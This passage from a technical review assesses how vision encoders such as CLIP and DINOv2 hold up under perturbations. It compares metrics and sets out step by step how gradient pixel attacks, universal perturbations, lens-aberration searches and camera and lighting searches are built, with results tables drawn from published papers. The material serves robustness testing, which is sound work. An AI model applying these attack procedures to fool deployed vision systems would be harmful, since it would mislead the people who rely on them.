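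They then attached heads to the strongest encoders. The table gives the effect of five of the nine perturbations. The classification results are for ImageNet, and the depth results are for photographs of indoor scenes.

| Perturbation | CLIP, zero-shot accuracy | DINOv2, linear-probe accuracy | DINOv2, depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 0.35 |
| Contrast | −1.1 points | −0.2 points | no change |
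| JPEG compression | −3.3 points | −2.0 points | +0.02 |
| Frost | −7.0 points | −3.0 points | +0.12 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 points | −4.4 points | +0.04 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −9.4 points | −3.7 points | +0.03 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that downstream performance worsens roughly linearly as the embeddings spread. Across the nine perturbations, the average drop in ImageNet accuracy correlated with the average radius at 0.92 for the zero-shot classifier and 0.89 for the linear probe. On photographs of food, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93.

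Each correlation is calculated from only nine points from a single encoder. The depth plots also show averages over four large groups of images, which hides most of the scatter between individual images. The evidence suggests only that, for a given encoder, perturbations that move the embeddings further usually do more damage. But defocus blur moved CLIP's embeddings most, while frosted-glass blur reduced its accuracy more. The correlations don't show that an encoder with a smaller radius is more robust than another, because each encoder has its own scale of distances.

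### When a change of class barely moves the score

Suppose an encoder places every dog at (10, 1) and every cat at (10, −1). The cosine between them is

$$\cos=\frac{10\cdot 10+1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98$$

A perturbation that gives a dog the embedding of a cat, and so fools every system built on the encoder, would score only 0.01 on the cosine measure and 0.10 on the other two. The scores are low because the first coordinate, which is the same for all images, is much larger than the difference between the classes. A linear probe can still separate the classes by using only the second coordinate. Similarly, perturbations that greatly reduce the accuracy of VideoPrism, a video encoder, leave its cosine similarity high.

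Common image encoders also have a shared component, though a far smaller one. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped DINOv2 embeddings into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.298 between the cluster centres. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found an average cosine of around 0.3 between CLIP embeddings of everyday photographs. Subtracting the mean embedding reduced both averages to about zero. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues also subtract the mean before computing a cosine, because they consider the cosine meaningless otherwise. In the example, subtracting the mean of (10, 0) changes the dog's embedding to (0, 1) and the cat's to (0, −1), so their cosine becomes −1, the lowest possible value.

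Subtracting the mean removes the shared component but doesn't say how far is far. For that, a tester can divide the displacement by the typical distance between images of different classes:

$$D(x,x')=\frac{\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{\,y_i\neq y_j}\lVert e(x_i)-e(x_j)\rVert}$$

The dog that becomes a cat has moved by 2, and the two classes are 2 apart, so *D* is 1. The radii above can also be compared with a typical distance between embeddings. Two scaled embeddings with a cosine of 0.3 are 1.18 apart. CLIP's radius of 0.084 under JPEG compression is about 14% of half that distance, and DINOv2's 0.146 under defocus blur is about 25%. These percentages are rough because the 0.3 comes from other images, but they make the encoders look less fragile than Liu and colleagues suggest when they call them "generally non-robust". However, a typical distance overstates the gap between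 similar classes. Two breeds of terrier may be much closer together than a terrier and a teapot, so a small *D* can still change the breed.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, make a similar correction without labels. They report the share of random image pairs whose embeddings are closer together than those of an image and its perturbed copy. Ignoring labels makes little difference because, with 1,000 equally common classes, 99.9% of random pairs come from different classes. They searched for perturbations of up to 5% of the pixel range against seven encoders built on ResNet-50. After five search steps, the median share was 14% for one encoder, PixPro, and 81% for another, AMDIM. After fifty steps, it was 99.9% for all seven, so the measure no longer distinguished them.

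Petrov and Kwiatkowska also estimated how often a perturbed embedding lies closer to a randomly chosen other image than to its own original, and found that it happened at most 0.41% of the time. It seems that a perturbation can move an embedding farther than the distance between almost any two ordinary images and still leave it closer to its original than to nearly every other image. Such an embedding may not resemble any other class, and its distance from the original doesn't predict how a classifier will label it. No encoder did best on all of their measures, and they recommend using several.

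### When a large movement is harmless

Suppose the same encoder has a third coordinate that records fog. A dog in clear air is at (10, 1, 0), and the same dog in fog is at (10, 1, 5). The embedding has moved by 5, two and a half times the distance between a dog and a cat, yet a probe that uses the second coordinate still classifies the image as a dog. The movement reflects a real change in the scene, which a driving system might need to detect, but a search for the largest displacement would report it as a severe failure.

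An encoder's embeddings can carry information about how an image was processed, including changes too slight for people to see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 47 encoders to recognise this processing. For some encoders trained on images with text, the group that includes CLIP, the classifiers told apart six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 17%.

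How much these traces reduced accuracy depended on which images were being compared. Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower when all the examples had a different compression level from the test image than when they all shared its level. For some encoders, it fell much further when the only examples that shared the test image's compression level were from the wrong classes. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photograph to search for its match from the other type of camera. An encoder that found nearly every match could drop below 85% when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the query.

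Perturbing medical images can also move their embeddings a long way with a smaller effect on the task. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four chest X-ray encoders under noise, changes of brightness and contrast, and two attacks. Cosine similarity fell as low as 0.33. The largest fall in AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks diseased images above healthy ones, was 0.12. That is a serious loss, since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but it is not the complete breakdown that a cosine of 0.33 might have suggested.

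A small displacement is more informative than a large one. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound on how far the cosine with a text embedding *t* can change between two image embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\big|\cos(a,t)-\cos(b,t)\big|\ \le\ \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert a\rVert},\frac{2}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)\lVert a-b\rVert$$

They used the inequality to compare an original encoder with a fine-tuned one, but the same algebra applies to a clean image and a perturbed one. If the winning category leads the runner-up by more than twice the right-hand side, the zero-shot answer can't change. However, a large displacement isn't guaranteed to change the answer.

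### What a task loss settles and what it costs

Task loss avoids both errors because the head defines what counts as a failure. Moving along the fog coordinate doesn't affect a dog classifier's loss, while the small step from dog to cat raises it sharply. This method requires labelled images to train a probe or a depth head, and the result applies only to that head and its categories. The search itself can run without labels. Pulfer and colleagues compare the head's prediction on the perturbed image with its prediction on the clean one. This counts every changed prediction as a failure, including a wrong one that becomes right.

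Relying on one task causes problems in practice. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ways of making CLIP more robust. One trained it on perturbed images with a loss over the ImageNet categories, and the other penalised displacement from the original embedding. They put each encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model, and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tests. On clean images, the average fell from 76.2 to 61.6 with the ImageNet loss, but only to 71.1 with the displacement loss. The displacement version also scored higher on attacked images, 33.2 against 28.3. The ImageNet categories evidently leave out much of the information LLaVA uses from its encoder.

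For dense tasks, which require an output for every pixel, researchers must also choose which of the encoder's output vectors to move. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) moved the CLS token for classification and the patch vectors for segmentation and depth estimation. They compared these searches with searches that used each task's own loss, under the same limit on pixel changes. They tested a standard DINO encoder, the predecessor of DINOv2, and a copy made more robust by fine-tuning it to keep perturbed embeddings close to clean ones. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

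| Task | DINO encoder | No perturbation | Displacement search | Task-loss search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | Ordinary | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| | Hardened | 91 | 73 | 2 |
| Segmentation score (%) | Ordinary | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| | Hardened | 51 | 30 | 2 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | Hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On the ordinary encoder, the search that maximises displacement found nearly all the damage to classification and segmentation, but less of the damage to depth estimation. On the hardened encoder, it missed most of the failures. Fine-tuning had reduced displacement, but small movements in the directions the probe uses presumably remained possible. Measuring only displacement would have made this encoder look fairly robust.

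A loss from a single task can miss failures on other tasks. Pulfer and colleagues attacked a small DINOv2 encoder with image perturbations that changed pixels by about 1% of the brightness range, and measured their effect on both classification and segmentation.

| What the search pursued | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Displacement of the CLS token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
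| Displacement of the patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Errors in classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Errors in segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Searching with a task's own loss did the most damage to that task, but the segmentation search left 40.6% of classifications correct. Moving the patch vectors came close to the best result on both tasks. It also takes less compute when the rest of the system is large. Pulfer and colleagues shifted the embeddings of PaliGemma's SigLIP encoder without running its language model during the search, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.9% to 76.0%.

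When a perturbation shifts or bends the image, comparing patch vectors by position can count correct changes as displacement. For example, if a lens moves a chair to the next patch, the vector at the old position should change. A depth or segmentation loss has the same problem unless the tester warps the correct answer in the same way as the image.

Displacement relative to the distance between classes is a sensible first objective for an encoder with many possible uses, provided that the tester then checks the results with several heads. An encoder trained to resist displacement also needs a search on task loss, because the classifier can fail even when displacement is small.

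## Direct search over pixels, lenses, cameras and lighting

After choosing an objective, a tester looks for the change that raises it most. The most direct method treats every pixel value as a free variable and follows the encoder's gradient. The same method can adjust the errors of a simulated lens. A tester can also search over the settings of a simulated camera or lamp by trial and error, without gradients.

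### Projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent builds a harmful change out of many small steps. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because maximising a distance is the same as minimising a similarity. Let *J* be the objective, either displacement or task loss, and scale all pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. The search computes

$$x^{(0)}=x+u,\qquad x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla J\big(x^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

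where *u* is a small random change, *α* is the step size, *ε* is the perturbation budget and Π is the projection that enforces it. Step by step:

1. Add the small random change to the original image.
2. Run the encoder forwards and backwards to find out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases *J*.
3. Move every value by *α* in the direction that increases *J*.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than *ε* from its original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
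5. Repeat from the second step, often 50 times or more.

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets the search change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A pixel at (120, 64, 200) can become (128, 56, 208) but not (129, 64, 200). *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes images changed this much as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

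Such small changes can do great damage because there are so many of them. If *g* is the gradient, the best step within a limit of *α* per value is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\alpha}\ \sum_i g_i\delta_i=\alpha\sum_i|g_i|,\qquad\text{reached at }\ \delta_i=\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

A 224 by 224 RGB image has 150,528 values. Suppose moving any one of them across its whole range would raise the cross-entropy loss by 0.001. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss would then raise it by 4.7, which cuts the probability of the correct category from 95% to below 1%. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.01.

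This calculation assumes a constant gradient, but the gradient changes along the way, so the search recomputes it after every step. Silva and colleagues compared earlier attacks on CLIP's zero-shot classifier at 8/255, using 1,000 ImageNet images. A single-step attack reduced the accuracy of two CLIP encoders to 6.7% and 10.2%, while multi-step attacks reduced both to 0%.

The random start matters when the search maximizes displacement, because an unchanged image has zero displacement. That is the minimum, so the gradient of the squared distance or of the cosine is also zero there and gives no direction. The pseudocode in Pulfer and colleagues' paper starts from the original image and follows the plain gradient, not its sign, so in exact arithmetic the image would never change. Anyone repeating their test should check how the search starts in their released code.

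### DINOv2 and CLIP under pixel search

Pulfer and colleagues took 50 steps per image with a limit of 8/255 and set the overall root-mean-square change to about 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels. They saved the results as PNG files and reloaded them, so the perturbations had to survive rounding to whole levels. They also applied ordinary distortions to the same photographs. The table compares these with the earlier result for moving the patch vectors of the smallest DINOv2.

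| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Blur with a 21-pixel kernel | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 88.5 | 65.7 |
| Shrinking to 98 by 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |
| Searched perturbation | 0.1 | 11.6 |

Doubling the brightness changes most pixels far more than the searched perturbation does, but it reduces accuracy by only one point. The size of a pixel change is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy this encoder loses.

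Displacement searches also lowered scores on other tasks. On the easy queries in a test of finding photographs of the same Oxford building, the four sizes of DINOv2 scored between 82.1 and 87.9 with clean images. After the search, the three smaller encoders scored at most 1.6 and the largest scored 7.4. PaliGemma's captions also got worse when the search moved only its SigLIP embeddings. CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, fell from 131.4 to 33.0 with a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 brightness levels, and to 16.4 with the standard 2.6.

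Silva and colleagues also targeted attention, the weights a transformer uses to update each patch vector with a mixture of the others. Their search pushed the last layer's attention away from its original pattern. They compared this with moving the embedding and with attacking each task's own loss, at 8/255 on the smallest DINOv2.

| What the search pursued | Depth error (lower is better) | Segmentation score (0 to 1) |
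|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.49 | 0.420 |
| Displacement of the embedding | 1.44 | 0.026 |
| Change in attention | 1.50 | 0.008 |
| The task's own loss | 2.60 | 0.010 |

Disrupting attention did slightly more damage than moving the embedding on both tasks, and neither method needed labels. For depth, both did much less damage than the search on the task's own loss. The same was true of the displacement search on the original DINO.

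These perturbations are mostly specific to one set of weights. Pulfer and colleagues found that they carried over to other encoders only occasionally and without a clear pattern. Silva and colleagues made perturbations on a CLIP vision transformer and tested them on a convolutional CLIP encoder, where image-to-text retrieval failed in only about 6% of cases.

Fine-tuning the encoder can also stop perturbations from working. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 0.2% with the original weights, 10.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the network, and 92.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. The old perturbations no longer worked after full fine-tuning, but a new search on that encoder might have found others that did.

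None of these tests included DINOv3. *Dithering Defense*, from 2026, still uses the smallest DINOv2 as its main target, so the evidence on pixel searches lags behind the encoders that score best on ImageNet-C.

### Seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised

The tests above don't show whether an encoder's training method affects its vulnerability to such searches. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares eight ResNet-50 networks trained on the ImageNet training set. One was trained with the labels, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning that they learned from the images alone, for instance by giving two crops of the same photograph similar embeddings.

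They kept the encoders frozen, attacked each system in several ways and averaged the scores. On the classification tasks, they used both attacks that compute a new change for each image and universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image. The table orders the encoders by ImageNet accuracy under attack. "Other datasets" covers smaller classification tasks such as recognising cars, flowers and food.

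| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, attacked | Segmentation, attacked | Detecting people, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
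| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 |

On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised models that Çağatan and colleagues tested scored above the supervised network under attack, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored below it. They nonetheless describe self-supervised models as consistently more robust on ImageNet. All seven scored above the supervised network on the other classification datasets. On segmentation, the attacks removed between 73% and 78% of every encoder's score. On detection, three of the seven scored below the supervised network.

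The accuracy of around 35% under attack isn't directly comparable to the 0.1% that DINOv2 kept, because Çağatan and colleagues averaged over attacks of different strength, including some that use no gradients. A worst-case test would count only the most harmful attack on each image. Their scores are useful for comparing the eight networks under one mixture of attacks, but another mixture could reorder networks with similar scores.

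The training method alone is a poor predictor of an encoder's robustness, because the architecture also matters. DINO lost 55% of its ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet and 42% with a larger vision transformer, whereas MoCoV3 lost 46% with a ResNet and 61% with a vision transformer of similar size. These training methods date from 2020 and 2021, but Çağatan and colleagues also tested two sizes of the newer DINOv2 and found that its robustness was neither consistently high nor consistently low.

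A further measurement addresses how much of the embedding's movement reaches the classifier. For embeddings *f* and class scores *l*, with a prime marking the attacked image, they computed

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(1-\cos(l,l')\big)}{\operatorname{mean}\big(1-\cos(f,f')\big)}$$

A high *D* means a small rotation of the embedding produces a large rotation of the scores. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a *D* of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy to a single-step attack, while SimCLR had a *D* of 1.5 and lost 58%. With linear probes, *D* accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. The exact share is uncertain because there were only eight models, but the result fits the earlier finding that displacements of the same size can do different amounts of damage.

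Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet losses and losses on the other datasets after fine-tuning was 0.12 for per-image attacks and 0.88 for universal ones. With linear probes on frozen encoders, both correlations were around 0.8. An encoder's weakness to universal perturbations seems to persist through further training, so it is more useful to know than weakness to per-image attacks when other teams will adapt the encoder.

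### One perturbation for nine CLIP encoders

A universal perturbation has to work on images that the search has never seen. The search therefore maximises the average displacement over many images *x* for a single change *δ*:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_x\Big[d\big(e(x+\delta),\,e(x)\big)\Big]$$

where the condition on *δ* is the same per-value limit as before. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested whether one such change could also work on encoders that had played no part in making it. They limited it to 12/255 and added it to images from eight classification datasets. The nine test encoders included five from OpenAI, a SigLIP encoder and several larger models from other groups.

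The reported attack success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which equals 1 minus retention. This is slightly lower than the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified, because some images change from wrong to right and offset part of the fall.

| CLIP encoders available to the search | Fall on ImageNet (%) | Average fall on eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
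| 1 | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 |

All four rows have the same size limit, so size alone cannot explain the difference between 31% and 63%. The extra encoders made the search find something that many CLIP models share. The fall also varied by dataset. With 64 encoders available, it was 97.8% on CIFAR-100, another set of very small images, and 57.1% on STL-10, which has only ten categories.

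The same perturbation also affected systems that write text. On photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the caption score fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo and 29.6% for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0% of its score on questions from the VizWiz dataset, so the damage varies by system and task. Huang and colleagues used no vision-language model in the search, so these results support the concern about shared encoders.

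The perturbations are partly interpretable. Many contain building-like shapes and fragments that resemble text, and these patterns are clearer in the perturbations that do more damage. But Huang and colleagues report that CLIP encoders match the building-like patterns to unrelated concepts such as cheese. CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resemble such images, which suggests that the patterns reflect training data. These universal perturbations meet half of the definition of a failure mode because they cause repeated failures on new images. They don't meet the other half because nobody can yet describe them in a way that would let an engineer predict which photographs will cause failures.

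### Worst directions and random directions

Camera noise does not choose its direction to suit an encoder, so it is useful to know how encoders respond when the direction is random. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, measured this for nine ImageNet encoders, six trained and three with random weights. They pushed each image in 2,048 random directions at 17 sizes and compared the average squared displacement with a prediction from the encoder's sensitivity to tiny changes:

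$$r_\eta(x)=\frac{\mathbb E_v\,\lVert e(x+\eta v)-e(x)\rVert^2}{\eta^2\,\mathbb E_v\,\lVert J_e(x)\,v\rVert^2}$$

Here *v* is a random direction of length 1, *η* is the size of the change, and *J*ₑ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. A ratio of 1 means the response to tiny changes predicts the size of the response at *η*. They paired every direction with its opposite, which cancels an error that would otherwise make the ratio drift from 1 too early.

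In all six trained encoders, the ratio started near 1, rose to a peak and then fell. None of the three random encoders showed a comparable peak. This pattern was also absent in a network that had memorised shuffled labels, so it seems to come from learning something general about images. The rise means that an encoder can react more strongly to moderate changes than its response to tiny ones suggests.

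Part of the study used encoders trained on attacked images. This training cut the predicted response to tiny changes about 2,000-fold in squared distance, or about 45-fold in distance, and moved the peak to changes 10 to 30 times larger. The peak also grew with stronger training. Extrapolating from tiny changes would therefore overestimate how stable these encoders are under larger ones.

Szymkowiak and colleagues did not measure worst directions, but their set-up allows a lower bound on the gap. For tiny changes, the average squared response over random directions is the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian divided by the number of pixel values *n*. The worst direction gives the largest squared singular value *σ*². An embedding of length *m* allows at most *m* non-zero singular values, so

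$$\frac{\text{worst squared response}}{\text{average squared response}}=\frac{n\,\sigma_{\max}^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\ \ge\ \frac{n}{m}$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the worst direction moves it at least 8.6 times as far as a typical random direction. The small vision transformer in the study has only 384, so the factor is at least 20. The actual factor is probably larger for both, because encoders rarely respond equally in all their sensitive directions.

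Random noise will practically never align closely with a worst direction. In 150,528 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above 0.1 with a given direction is below 1 in 10³²⁶. This explains how an encoder can tolerate visible grain but fail under a change that nobody notices. This reasoning doesn't apply to blur, fog or shadow, because their effects on pixels are far from random.

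### Lens coefficients, blur and the gradient back

Lens errors are a good candidate for a more realistic search because every camera has them and a few numbers can describe them. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions*, a 2025 workshop paper, introduced Adverse Lens Corruption, which uses gradients to find the lens blur that harms a classifier most. *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances*, a 2026 journal article by Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, develops the subject further.

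The search varies the Zernike coefficients *A* in OpticsBench's blur formulas. For one colour, with *g* for the wave leaving the lens and *k* for the blur kernel, or point spread function, the steps from the coefficients to the image are

$$g=P\,e^{-2\pi i\sum_n A_nZ_n},\qquad k=\big|\mathcal F\{g\}\big|^2,\qquad x'=k*x$$

The sum in the exponent is the wavefront error, measured in wavelengths of light, *P* is the lens opening, and *x′* is the blurred image given to the encoder.

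Every step is differentiable, so the chain rule leads from the objective back to each coefficient. Ordinary backpropagation gives the effect of each blurred pixel *p* on *J*, and two more formulas do the rest:

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial A_n}=4\pi\,\operatorname{Im}\Big(\overline{\mathcal F\{g\}}\;\mathcal F\{Z_n g\}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial A_n}=\sum_p\frac{\partial J}{\partial x'_p}\left(\frac{\partial k}{\partial A_n}*x\right)_{\!p}$$

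The bar denotes the complex conjugate and Im the imaginary part. The first formula gives the change in the blur when error *n* increases slightly, and the second gives how much that change harms the encoder. The search then moves the coefficients in the harmful direction, brings them back within their budget and blurs the original image again.

The starting point matters here, as it does with pixels. At a perfect lens, the first formula gives a derivative of exactly zero for defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration, because a small positive amount of any of them produces the same blur as an equal negative amount. Coma has a non-zero derivative because changing its sign flips the smear to the other side. A search that started from a perfect lens would therefore add coma and similar lopsided errors first, whether or not they were the most harmful. Starting from several random lenses avoids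 this.

An optical engineer can easily see which errors to control from a result such as "0.3 wavelengths of coma and 0.1 of astigmatism". Each error also has a recognisable look. According to the software documentation in janssen's *Zernike Polynomials and Optical Aberrations*, defocus widens a point evenly, astigmatism stretches it into an ellipse, coma gives it a comet's tail and spherical aberration surrounds it with a halo.

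Optics also offers a meaningful budget. The Strehl ratio *S* compares the peak brightness of a blurred point with that of a perfect lens. With each shape *Z* scaled to a root-mean-square value of 1, and for small errors,

$$S\approx\exp\Big(-4\pi^2\sum_nA_n^2\Big)$$

Under the common Maréchal criterion, a lens is good if *S* exceeds 0.8, which requires a total error below about one fourteenth of a wavelength. A search within that limit would test whether an encoder can fail on photographs taken through a good lens. The search might well find nothing, because photographs are usually shrunk to a few hundred pixels across before they reach the encoder, which removes fine blur. Larger limits suit cheap or ageing lenses, but a large enough limit allows the search to blur any object beyond recognition.

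The budget should also reflect that a camera has one lens. A search that picks a new lens for every photograph overstates the danger, because real lenses aren't chosen to make the encoder fail on a particular image. Searching for the single lens that maximises the average loss over many photographs is much closer to modelling a badly made camera. Some variation between images is still reasonable, because blur changes with focus, temperature and position in the picture.

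Manufacturers more often test tolerances with random draws. *Task-Driven Lens Design* (2023) gave each of six simulated lenses three random sets of manufacturing and assembly errors and measured a classifier's accuracy. For each lens, the three results differed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that typical copies of a lens perform similarly, but if 5% of copies were seriously bad, three draws would miss them 86% of the time. A worst-case search looks for such copies directly, but it doesn't measure how often the factory makes them.

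Müller and colleagues noted in 2023 that an optimised attack requires full knowledge of the model, while OpticsBench needs only clean images and a set of filters. The worst lens for one encoder may be harmless to another, so a tester has to repeat the search for each. A search over blur kernels alone leaves out sensor noise and the camera's own sharpening, as do the 100 simulated lenses of LensCorruptions.

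### Cameras and lights without gradients

Moving a camera or a lamp changes which surfaces are visible and where shadows fall. Many rendering programs give no gradients for these changes, and a tester may have access only to a model's answers. CMA-Search, which Spandan Madan and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no gradients from the renderer or the model. It uses an evolution strategy called covariance matrix adaptation, which repeatedly draws a batch of candidates and uses the best of them to guide the next batch.

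For a camera, the free numbers *θ* could be three for its position, three for its orientation and one for its zoom. Each round draws *q* candidates from a normal distribution with mean *m* and covariance *s*²*C*, renders a picture for each, and measures how badly the model does. It then moves the mean towards the *b* most harmful candidates:

$$\theta_j\sim\mathcal N\big(m,\,s^2C\big),\quad j=1,\dots,q,\qquad\qquad m\leftarrow\sum_{j=1}^{b}w_j\,\theta_{(j)}$$

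The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for more harmful candidates, with θ₍₁₎ the most harmful. The method also adapts *C* so that the next batch spreads further in directions that have worked. If the model tends to fail when the camera rises and tilts together, the search soon tries more combinations of the two. Twenty candidates per round for 50 rounds would take 1,000 renderings for one starting scene.

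CMA-Search found failures in 71% of cases by moving the camera and in 42% by changing the light. The models had trained on images rendered with cameras and lights from the same range, so unfamiliar viewpoints cannot fully explain the failures. The tests used classifiers from 2021 and simulated scenes, so they are not direct evidence about DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The lens searches of 2025 and 2026 also vary physical parameters, but they change the optics, not the scene.

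A rate such as 71% should be compared with the rate from random sampling. If a model fails on 1% of random camera positions, trying 300 independent random positions for each object would find a failure for 95% of the objects. The search is useful only if it finds failures with fewer renderings, or closer to the starting position, than random draws from the same range.

A small space of settings may not need a search. ImageNet-ES photographed its test pictures under only 27 manual camera settings, so anyone can find the worst one for an encoder by checking them all. With seven continuous parameters, a grid of ten steps each would need ten million renderings per object, and a guided search becomes worthwhile.

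### When pixel attacks almost always succeed

The search spaces in this section differ greatly in how much a successful search reveals about an encoder. Pixel searches do little to distinguish encoders because nearly every encoder fails them. At 8/255, they reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0% and DINOv2's to 0.1%. Even at 2/255, where each pixel value can move by at most two levels, the label-free embedding search by Silva and colleagues changed 96.5% to 98.1% of the answers from three vision transformers. Yet the leading encoders differ by more than ten points in mean corruption error (mCE).

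| What the search varies | Free numbers | Could a camera produce the result? | What a tester can read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, separately for each image | 150,528 at 224 by 224 | Practically never by chance | A faint pattern, different for each image |
| Pixels, one change for all images | 150,528, shared | Practically never by chance | One pattern, sometimes with visible shapes |
| Lens errors | Roughly 10 to 40 | Yes, if the budget matches real lenses | Amounts of named errors, such as coma |
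| Camera position and zoom | 7 | Yes, if the scene is realistic | A viewpoint and field of view |
| Lights | A few per lamp | Yes, if the scene is realistic | Positions, colours and brightness |

Pixel attacks almost always succeed, largely because they can change so many values. Each change has a tiny harmful effect, and 150,528 such effects add up. A search over seven camera settings has far fewer effects to combine, so it can fail, and a failure then provides some information about the encoder. If a thorough search over lens errors finds no harmful lens within the factory's tolerances, the manufacturer has some evidence that the encoder can handle those errors.

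Pixel searches become more informative when the tester stops asking whether they succeed. For each image, one can record the smallest budget at which the answer changes and compare the medians:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\big\{\varepsilon:\ \text{some change within }\varepsilon\text{ makes the answer wrong}\big\}$$

This measure distinguishes an encoder that fails at 1/255 from one that fails at 4/255, whereas both fail in a test at 8/255. Encoders hardened against attacks also differ visibly at a fixed budget, as the gap between displacement and task-loss searches on the hardened DINO showed. Universal perturbations leave even ordinary encoders with enough accuracy to compare, and how well these perturbations still work after fine-tuning matters to anyone who adapts a public model.

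For security, near-certain success is an important result in itself, because an attacker who can edit the file needs only one change that works, whether or not a camera could have produced it. Pulfer and colleagues point out that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped, so even this threat depends on how the image is processed before it reaches the encoder.

A search over physical parameters covers only the changes that somebody thought to include, so a search over lens settings will not reveal that an encoder fails behind a scratched window. The search can also reach extreme settings where a person would fail too, such as a camera so close that the object fills the frame with a single colour. Before counting such a result as the encoder's failure, a tester should check that people can still recognise the object and that nearby settings also fail.

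## Networks trained to generate perturbations

A gradient search must be rerun for every image. A perturbation generator is a second network that learns from many images and can then output a harmful change for any image in one pass. Fifty search steps on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images take 2.5 million forward and backward passes through the encoder. Training a generator for ten rounds on the same images would take 500,000, and generating perturbations afterward requires no gradients.

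The saving costs some strength, because one set of weights has to serve every image. Let *J* be the objective, *G* a generator with weights *φ*, and *S* the set of allowed changes. If the generator is able to output the same pattern for every image, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb E_x\big[J(x+\delta)\big]\ \le\ \max_\phi\,\mathbb E_x\big[J(G_\phi(x))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}J(x+\delta)\Big]$$

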